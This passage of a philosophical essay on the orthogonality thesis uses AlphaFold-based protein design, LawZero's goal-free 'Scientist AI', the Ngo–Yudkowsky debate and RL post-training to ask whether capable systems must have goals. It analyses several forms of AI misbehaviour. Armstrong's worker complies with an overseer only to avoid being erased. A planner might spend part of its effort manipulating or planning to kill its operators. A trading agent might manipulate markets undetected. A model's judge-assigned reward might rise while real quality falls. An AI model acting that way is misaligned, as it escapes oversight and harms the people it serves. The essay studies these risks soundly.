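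Wicky, Milles and colleagues (2022) ran into this problem in *Hallucinating symmetric protein assemblies* when they used AlphaFold 2 to design symmetrical groups of identical proteins. They picked 150 designs with confident AlphaFold predictions and put the genes for them into bacteria. Almost none of the proteins dissolved properly, and none of the few that partly dissolved passed both of the next tests. The researchers suspected that the search had found "adversarial" sequences, which get confident predictions although they make no physical sense.

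Most of what the search had found was still usable. Wicky and colleagues kept the designed shapes and used a different network, ProteinMPNN, to generate new sequences for them. Of 96 new designs, bacteria produced 71 in large amounts, and at least 21 formed groups of the right size. Seven crystal structures matched the designs with a median error of 0.6 Å. Most of the original sequences had also failed a check by a separate structure predictor, but nearly all the new ones passed.

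This suggests that a general remedy is to check the chosen answer with a second predictor that makes different mistakes. In the example with a million sequences, a second predictor that wrongly approved one in 100 of the bad designs would leave about one bad design alongside the ten good ones. Li and colleagues tested the idea by designing short chains to attach to an enzyme. Of the 13 designs on which two versions of AlphaFold agreed, 5 attached, compared with 2 of the 13 on which the second version disagreed. These numbers are too small to show how much the check helps, but the difference is in the expected direction.

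A search that relies on a predictor makes more mistakes with some targets than with others. *Designing novel solenoid proteins with in silico evolution* describes a search for solenoids, proteins with a repeating, coiled structure. For β-solenoids, the search took as few as five rounds to reach designs that AlphaFold 2 predicted with confidence, much faster than for the other types, but the designs failed in the laboratory. An agent that wanted β-solenoids would therefore be less competent than one that wanted proteins AlphaFold 2 predicts more accurately. This is a small failure of orthogonality, because the system's performance depends on its goal.

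A defender of the thesis can reply that the fault is in the predictor. *AlphaFold 2, but not AlphaFold 3, predicts confident but unrealistic β-solenoid structures* found that AlphaFold 3 doesn't make this mistake. Armstrong's oracle is accurate by definition, so the argument doesn't depend on every predictor being good enough. This reply is fair, but it makes the argument more demanding, because the oracle has to be accurate about whatever an agent with any goal might ask, including very strange plans that nobody has tried.

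### The cost of separating goals from abilities

The post *orthogonality is expensive* objects to designs in which one component predicts, another plans and a third supplies the goal. Engineers can in principle replace any of the three without changing the others, as BAGEL's users do. But it is more efficient to train a system to choose good actions for one goal directly. Such a system may be bad at everything else and may never learn facts that would matter only for a different goal.

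*Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* calls the approach that needs less computation per use "amortised", because the computation done in training is spread over many later uses. A delivery driver who has memorised the best routes from a depot is faster than one who works out each route from a map, but has to learn new routes if the depot moves, while the driver with the map can cope with the change.

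Designing a protein by search can take far more computing time than predicting a structure. A single AlphaFold 2 prediction can take about a minute, but in Wicky and colleagues' work, design by search took about a day of ordinary processor time for a single chain and a week for a group of seven. They expected generative networks, which produce new structures more directly, to make more complex designs possible. Using such networks would be a move towards amortised design, though it needn't tie a network to one target if users can specify the target as an input.

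The post limits this objection by distinguishing orthogonality in design, meaning that engineers could build a system for any goal, from orthogonality at runtime, meaning that one system could switch between goals as it operates. The post is about runtime, but one commenter considers orthogonality in design the core of the thesis. A million specialised machines, each with one fixed goal, could satisfy orthogonality in design.

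The need for extra resources doesn't obviously contradict Yudkowsky's strong form of the thesis either, because the machine needs them for being ready to serve many goals, not for pursuing a strange one. A machine built only to make paperclips could take the same shortcuts as a machine built only to cure diseases.

The oracle argument is more vulnerable because it relies on a single predictor that can serve any goal. If building such a general predictor would take far too much computation, we can learn less from Armstrong's argument about the machines people are likely to make. A commenter in the forum thread *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"* replies that a system can plan explicitly even if its components are learned, and gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind. BindCraft is another example, since AlphaFold's fast, learned predictions make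 its search practical. But both work in narrow fields, and nobody knows how quickly the required computation would grow for a predictor that could answer questions about everything.

### Whose goal a combined system has

When a scientist designs a protein with AlphaFold, the goal could belong to her, to the search program, to AlphaFold or to all three together. *Behind the Paper* explains that the BindCraft team chose to work on proteins that cause allergies because two of its members have allergies. That motive clearly belongs to the team, since AlphaFold predicted how proteins fit together and would have done the same for anyone else.

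The search program is a less clear case. The researchers set the software to make predictions sharper, but they didn't specify which shape to produce. Anishchenko's statement in the Institute for Protein Design's *Deep learning dreams up new protein structures* (2021) that "at no point did we guide the software toward a particular outcome" is true only of the shape. The search consistently moved toward sharp predictions from thousands of random starting points, so it arguably has a goal on Armstrong's informal test. On Butlin's account it probably doesn't, because it never learned what its choices lead to.

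If the search program has a goal, it differs from the scientists' goal. Wicky and colleagues wanted proteins that worked, so they changed the method when their 150 designs failed. The search program had already done what it was built to do, since the designs had excellent confidence scores.

An AI agent could take the scientist's place. Suppose someone asks it to find an enzyme that breaks down a pollutant, and it uses AlphaFold to compare candidates. The agent could continue the search with another predictor if AlphaFold became unavailable, but AlphaFold would not keep looking for the enzyme if the agent stopped. The goal therefore belongs to the agent, or to the agent and its tools together, and AlphaFold only makes it easier to achieve. Finding the enzyme might not be a final goal, because the agent may want the enzyme only as a way of doing what the user asked.

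Combined systems are more complicated when the parts have their own goals. Armstrong imagines an AI made of a capable worker that wants above all to survive and a simple overseer that will erase it unless it meets some target. The worker uses all its intelligence to meet the target, but only to stay alive. Armstrong compares this to an employee who does a job for the money, and he counts the target as a goal of the whole AI. The overseer can be simple as long as it has something to threaten the worker with. It wouldn't have to threaten a predictor like AlphaFold, which has no competing goal.

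## Do capable systems without goals count against the thesis?

Bostrom's graph covers nearly every combination of intelligence and final goal, but it has no obvious place for a system with some intelligence and no final goal. If AlphaFold is such a system, it may look like a counterexample to the orthogonality thesis. Perhaps Bostrom was wrong to think of intelligent machines as having goals, and engineers never need to build a highly intelligent machine with a bad goal.

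AlphaFold doesn't count against the thesis, because the thesis doesn't imply that every intelligent system has a goal. But arguments about the risks of AI usually depend on very capable systems having goals, and it is much less clear whether they will.

### "Any goal" and "some goal"

It is easy to confuse these two claims:

- Any goal: for nearly every level of intelligence and nearly every final goal, there is a possible agent that has both.
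- Some goal: every highly intelligent system has a final goal.

Either claim could be true without the other. Suppose engineers built, for every possible goal, a highly intelligent machine that had it, whether the goal was making paperclips or feeding people. Suppose they also built a highly intelligent oracle with no goals. Then "any goal" would be true, but "some goal" would be false because of the oracle. If instead every highly intelligent system inevitably came to care only about human welfare, "some goal" would be true and "any goal" would be false.

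Bostrom claims that an intelligent system could have any goal, not that it must have one. A system without goals could refute only the claim that every generally intelligent system has some goal, and AlphaFold is too narrow to do even that. It does refute the claim that every system with superhuman skill at a hard intellectual task has a goal, but someone who thinks that general intelligence brings goals with it can accept that result.

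Goalless systems would count against the thesis only if high intelligence prevented a system from having goals, or from having most of them. AlphaFold gives no reason to think it does. AlphaFold seems to lack goals because of how its engineers trained it, and nothing suggests that it would have had goals if it were worse at predicting. People have both general intelligence and goals. And if Armstrong's oracle argument works, attaching a simple agent to a goalless predictor would produce a combined system that has a goal.

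Whether a system has any goals matters more in arguments about AI risk than it does for the thesis itself. The thesis implies only that a superintelligence with a harmful goal is possible. To show that AI is actually dangerous in this way, one also has to argue that people will build something that capable, that it will have goals concerning the outside world, that these goals will conflict with what people want, and that it will be able to act on them. The thesis supports the claim about conflict, because it means that nobody can rely on intelligence to produce good goals. Bostrom's view that very different goals lead to similar means, such as acquiring resources, also supports it. But neither is a reason to expect the system to have goals. If people could get the benefits of superintelligence from a system without goals, they could avoid this particular danger even if the thesis were true.

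### A general predictor designed to have no goals

Researchers at LawZero, an organisation that works on safe AI, are trying to build a capable system without goals. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues describe an AI that would understand the world without preferring any particular outcome. They accept that intelligence can be separated from any particular goal, and their project assumes that it can also be separated from having goals at all.

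"Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks" divides agency into three "pillars", each of which comes in degrees. Affordances are the actions available to a system. Goal-directedness is its capacity to prefer some outcomes in its environment to others. Intelligence is its ability to learn, remember and reason. The paper proposes a system called Scientist AI, which would have a great deal of intelligence, few affordances and as little goal-directedness as possible. AlphaFold already has few affordances, and it differs from Scientist AI mainly in that it covers far fewer subjects.

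Their test for goal-directedness is stricter than it first appears. An ordinary classifier passes as having no goal, because its training simply fits it to observations, but a classifier that gives one class double weight counts as having a preference. Suppose the evidence leaves it equally likely that a protein is a helix or a sheet. An ordinary classifier does best by reporting 50% for each. If the training loss counts helices twice, the best report for a helix is

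(2 × 0.5) / (2 × 0.5 + 0.5) ≈ 67%

The second classifier is biased towards helices, but it seems odd to say that it prefers them. Similarly, a bathroom scale that adds two kilos to every reading isn't trying to make anyone heavier. AlphaFold's loss contains weights and caps that its engineers chose by hand, so someone applying the test strictly might find slight preferences in AlphaFold too. The test may still be useful to engineers, who have good reason to avoid any bias, but failing it is weak evidence of a goal.

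The planned system has two parts. An estimator gives probabilities for statements, and a generator proposes hypotheses, explanations and arguments. Only the estimator has to be neutral. The generator may produce misleading or self-serving arguments, because its output has no effect unless the estimator approves it. Fornasiere and colleagues compare this to proof systems in mathematics, where a limited but trustworthy checker can make good use of a powerful but untrusted prover.

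Training on human writing is a problem for an estimator, because people write to persuade, entertain and sell things. LawZero's answer is to rewrite the training data so that each claim is attributed to its source. The false claim "The Sun revolves around the Earth" becomes the true claim that Ptolemy wrote it. A network trained on many flat-Earth posts in this form learns about the people who write them, and need not conclude that the Earth is flat. AlphaFold would have benefited from something similar, because its training treated the structures in the archive as the truth, although strictly speaking they are what experimenters reported.

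### Training that ignores consequences

The most important part of the proposal is a training rule that Fornasiere and colleagues call consequence invariance. Under this rule, nothing in the training signal may depend on what the estimator's predictions cause. This excludes ordinary reinforcement learning and any other method that rewards a prediction for its effects on later predictions. The researchers start with a random network, which is too disorganised to have a lasting goal, and hope the rule will stop it from acquiring goals as it is trained into a disinterested predictor.

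AlphaFold's main training followed this rule, since its predictions didn't affect its later training examples, though nobody adopted the rule for safety reasons. AlphaFold therefore shows, in one narrow field, how much skill this kind of training can produce.

A general predictor's answers can change what it is predicting, whereas a protein folds the same way whatever AlphaFold predicts. Suppose that many people trust a general predictor, and someone asks it how likely a bank is to fail this month. If it predicts 95%, customers withdraw their money and the bank fails 95% of the time. If it predicts 5%, they leave their money where it is and the bank fails 5% of the time. Both answers would be accurate, so accuracy alone doesn't settle which one to give, even though the choice affects whether the bank fails.

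As a remedy, LawZero proposes instead asking the predictor in training how likely the event would be if its answer were *q*. In the example, the right reply is 95% when *q* is 95% and 5% when *q* is 5%. The predictor can report both answers without choosing between them. But nobody can run both versions of the month to check the replies, and Fornasiere and colleagues say that getting accurate answers to such questions is an open problem. They are still testing the parts of their design, so it is too early to say whether a general predictor built this way would stay free of goals.

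### Predictors that imitate agents

Language models are the most general predictors built so far, and they learned from text by and about agents. The forum post *FAQ: What the heck is goal agnosticism?*, from the time of GPT-4 and Claude 2, argues that this training need not give them goals of their own. It calls a system "goal agnostic" if nobody can accurately describe it as having unconditional preferences about the outside world. Such a system may behave as if it wanted something after a particular input, but it has no aim that it pursues across all inputs.

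A predictor of this kind is often called a simulator. Given the start of a story, it can continue the speech of a detective or of the murderer he is chasing without needing to share either character's goals. A good predictor can also predict bad decisions, just as a grandmaster can often guess a beginner's next blunder. In principle, then, one predictor could imitate agents with nearly any goal and any level of skill up to its own limits. This is close to the orthogonality thesis, except that the intelligence is the predictor's and the goals that vary are those of the agents it imitates.

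The post uses chess and antichess, a variant in which players try to lose their pieces, to argue that training should produce such a system. Suppose a network learns to predict players of both games. If it develops a general preference for losing pieces, it will predict ordinary chess badly, and training will weaken that preference wherever it makes predictions worse. The network will be left with a tendency to lose pieces in antichess and keep them in chess. When the training data covers millions of people, programs and physical processes, any single preference is very unlikely to improve predictions everywhere.

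This leaves the possibility that a language model wants to predict well, like the imagined Seeker, and steers towards easy predictions by favouring words that lead to predictable text. The *FAQ* replies that such steering raises the loss. Say that the next word in some context is "yes" 60% of the time and "no" 40% of the time. Honest probabilities give an average loss of

−(0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.4 × ln 0.4) ≈ 0.67

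If the model outputs 90% and 10% instead, because conversations that begin with "yes" are easier to predict, its average loss on this word rises to about 0.98. Its loss on later words doesn't fall, because the training text is already written. The post accepts that the result would be different if engineers rewarded a model for its total number of correct predictions over text it had helped write.

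This is a good argument that predictive training doesn't encourage goals, but a weaker one that goals can't arise, and the post's author admits to having no proof. The network might predict all sorts of agents using a part that is good at pursuing any goal, and that part might eventually acquire an aim of its own. The author thinks this is unlikely because training would act against the new aim long before the network could hide it. The author gives about a 70% chance that some roughly goal-agnostic design could provide strongly superhuman abilities in a usable form.

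Even if a predictor has no goal, a character that it imitates can do harm. If someone asks for the next action of a ruthless and brilliant hacker and connects the output to a computer that carries it out, the resulting attack can hurt people. The post concedes this and compares a goal-agnostic system to a machine with an enormous switch that has very few dangerous positions, though someone still has to choose the position. As far as anyone knows, AlphaFold has no dangerous positions of this kind, because its training data contains no agents to imitate.

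### Whether the danger is in the agent or the plan

In September 2021, the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued in an online conversation with Yudkowsky that AIs could come to understand the world much better than people do while being significantly less "agentic". He thought that systems trained mainly to predict would lack many of the mechanisms people use to pursue goals. He suggested that people want power largely because their ancestors evolved in conditions that rewarded it.

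Yudkowsky replied by analogy that it would be very hard to train a system that drives red cars well but can't drive blue ones, because the two skills have almost everything in common. He thought people imagine doing science and taking over the world as separate skills because they don't know what each involves. Even proving a theorem involves goals, since a mathematician proves smaller results on the way to larger ones.

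He nonetheless thought it plausible that engineers could build a superhuman prover of formal theorems that wasn't an agent. Science worried him more, because a scientist has to form hypotheses about the real world and plan experiments, and planning an experiment means searching for actions that will produce informative results. An AI that only interpreted observations it had no part in producing would fall between the prover and the scientist, and would perhaps be less dangerous than an active scientist. AlphaFold is roughly in this position, since people ran the experiments it learned from.

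Ngo then asked why a system couldn't produce plans without pursuing anything, much as the visual cortex recognises objects, and leave people to decide whether to carry them out. Yudkowsky answered that this was like asking for "nonwet water", because a plan is a route through the world to some result, and finding one requires working out which actions lead there. If a machine produces a plan that would kill its operators along the way, it doesn't matter much whether the machine wanted them dead.

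Ngo refined the example into a system that takes a hypothetical situation and a goal and returns a plan. Yudkowsky agreed that the idea was coherent and that such a system would be noticeably less dangerous, though still dangerous. But he argued that someone could give the same system a description of the real world, and it would then plan for the real world without any internal change. He located the danger in "the structure of planning" rather than in whether a system cares about reality. Nate Soares, who was moderating, pointed out that describing a plan is different from carrying it out. Yudkowsky accepted the difference but said that a single extra command could remove it.

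This argument is strongest for tasks where most of the plans that work involve getting money, power or control over people. A list of every plan that would make a company worth ten trillion dollars would probably include many that no decent person would follow, while a list of every way to win a given chess position contains only chess moves. The argument has to explain where between these cases the danger begins, and the phrase "powerful plans" doesn't explain that.

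Ngo similarly noted that machines already beat people at many tasks without being able to search widely enough even to try to take over the world, and Yudkowsky agreed. Ngo suggested that causal reasoning, long-term memory and self-awareness are abilities that a system can have to different degrees, depending on its training. A system that only answers questions would have little use for most of them. He also hoped that training could produce a planner that spent 99% of its effort on the problem and 1% on manipulating the people who would carry out the plan. Yudkowsky said that even 1% would be lethal in a system able to design microscopic machines, since it might be enough to complete one thought about how to kill the operators.

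They also disagreed about whether training would create abilities that it didn't directly reward. Ngo proposed comparing how much a system that designs such machines would gain from learning to model people with how much it would gain from getting better at engineering. Yudkowsky replied that humans can build nuclear reactors even though reactors never helped their ancestors to have children. Evolution selected for making hand axes and outwitting rivals, he argued, and the same genes later turned out to be good for physics. Ngo thought humans were a special case. Because so little knowledge fits in the genes, each generation has to relearn almost everything, which favours very general learning abilities. A neural network keeps what it learned, so training puts less pressure on it to become that general.

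### AlphaFold in the exchange

In the same conversation, Yudkowsky recalled that some people in 2008 had doubted that even a superintelligence could solve protein folding. He had been confident that it could, but said he could not have predicted that a system with so little general intelligence would do it by 2021. Ngo asked how designing a tiny self-assembling computer differed from predicting how proteins fold. Yudkowsky answered that if there were no difference in kind, people could perhaps design such machines with a hypothetical "AlphaFold 3" as safe as AlphaFold 2, but he did not believe this. The actual AlphaFold 3, released three years later, does not design machines.

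AlphaFold's success gives Ngo's side some support. Protein folding looked as if it might need a very general scientific intelligence, but a network limited to that problem was enough. A narrow predictor may also solve other problems that seem to need a brilliant agent. Yudkowsky counted something like this among the more plausible lucky surprises. He thought that many overlapping shallow patterns might be enough for a system to design tiny machines without ever learning about people, although he did not expect it.

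Yudkowsky described the dangerous activity as searching for an input to "a result function and then a result-scoring function" that produces a high score. In protein design, AlphaFold is only the result function, and the scores and the search come from elsewhere, so it is one part of such a system rather than a small version of it. These searches are fairly safe because they cover only amino acid sequences and a person decides what to make. AlphaFold therefore doesn't show what would happen if the result function covered the whole world, including the people who read the results.

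In a later conversation, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed how much the surprises of deep learning should change anyone's mind. By Ngo's summary, Yudkowsky accepted that deep learning had produced powerful abilities without systems that repeatedly improve themselves, but thought this was a good reason to doubt his view of goal-seeking only if another, equally surprising revolution was likely before general AI arrived. This seems a little too quick. If powerful abilities have already arrived by one unexpected route, it is reasonable to be less sure which route general abilities will take, though not to assume that it will be safe.

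### Pressure to turn tools into agents

Even if general predictors without goals are possible, people might not be content with them. In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that advanced AI could take the form of a tool. Gwern later argued against him that there is pressure to turn tools into agents. A tool that recommends a purchase is slower than an agent that makes it, because someone has to read the recommendation first.

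The *FAQ* accepts that this pressure exists. Organisations that compete tend to win against those that don't, a system that pursues a goal directly will do better at that goal, and even small increases in agency make a system more useful. But it replies that an agent is useful only if its user can say what it should do. An agent with a badly specified goal tends to achieve it in some absurd way that is often useless to the user as well as dangerous. Anyone who tries such an agent will notice the problem and have a commercial reason to stop.

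The reply works well only when the user is the one who suffers from the agent's mistakes. A trading firm may be very satisfied with an agent that makes money by manipulating the market, as long as nobody catches it. For the reply to work, the firm also has to notice the problem while it is still small enough to correct.

The pressure has also led researchers who wanted new proteins to put AlphaFold inside search programs, but they left its weights unchanged. With language models, people have gone further and changed the weights themselves.

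### Language models trained to act

Fornasiere and colleagues say that a model that only fits the distribution of human text isn't goal-directed. They say people can easily make it goal-directed by placing it in a program that carries out its outputs, training it further on examples of following instructions, or training it with reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning has become a dominant way of finishing a language model, according to *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026). The model starts as a text predictor, which engineers call the base model. It then writes responses, receives rewards for them and becomes more likely to produce the kinds that earned more. The engineers also penalise it for moving too far from the base model, because otherwise its language can drift away from normal text. In a common version of this method, the ideal result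 is

new probability of a response ∝ base probability × exp(reward / *k*)

where a larger *k* means a stronger pull towards the base model. Suppose a base model that sees a report of a software fault responds 1% of the time by testing a repair and trying again until it works. If that response earns a reward of 1, every other response earns 0, and *k* is 0.2, the response becomes exp(5), or about 148, times as likely relative to the others. Its probability rises from 1% to 60%. With *k* at 0.1, it would be more than 99%.

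MacDermott and colleagues use almost the same formula to model a system with a goal, but theirs starts from random guessing instead of the base model's habits. So after such training, knowing what the engineers rewarded helps a great deal in predicting what the model will do. It doesn't follow that the model wants reward, for the reasons Turner gives. But the formula does show how a predictor that could imitate a persistent worker, and rarely did, can come to behave like one nearly all the time.

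The formula also implies that reward can't create a response that had zero probability under the base model. Experiments seem to fit this. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* reports that changing the base model, the prompts or the reward changes how often training succeeds. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) describes work by Gandhi and colleagues, who found that after reinforcement learning, base models differed in how much they checked their own work and backtracked from failed attempts.

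Checking and backtracking bring a system closer to having goals, according to several of the accounts on which AlphaFold has none. A model that detects a failed attempt and tries another is responding to the remaining error and getting around an obstacle. In 2021, Yudkowsky doubted that the first general AI would look exactly like GPT-3, partly because nobody could make GPT-3 search more deeply by turning up a setting. Backtracking partly provides that setting, since a model that can abandon a bad attempt can make use of extra time.

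These results concern problem solving, mostly in mathematics and programming, so they are only modest evidence about final goals. Training may make a model persist at an equation without giving it any goal that lasts after it stops. How the engineers give the reward probably matters. If they score single answers, the model is in much the same position as a system choosing between levers, which Butlin doesn't generally count as an agent. If they let it run programs, read the results and continue, and reward it only when a long task succeeds, an early action can earn credit for what it made possible later. Butlin requires this kind of learning, which AlphaFold never had, for a system to have a goal.

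The *FAQ* said that the fine-tuning of its day would probably move models only slightly away from goal agnosticism. It described heavy training on distant, infrequent rewards as a greater concern, because such rewards leave open how a model gets to the result and so allow many different goals. Training for mathematics and programming is often somewhat like this, because a program can check whether the final answer is right without judging the steps. A model can also earn higher rewards without doing more of what people wanted. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* notes earlier findings that a model's score from an automatic judge can keep rising while the real quality of its answers stops improving or gets worse.

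After engineers turn a predictor into an agent in this way, they still have the base model and can train a second copy with a different reward. One copy might learn to find faults in software in order to repair them, and the other in order to exploit them. Both would draw on the same knowledge of programming. If the two copies really had different final goals, they would be much better evidence for the orthogonality thesis than AlphaFold is, because they would combine similar and fairly general abilities with opposite aims.
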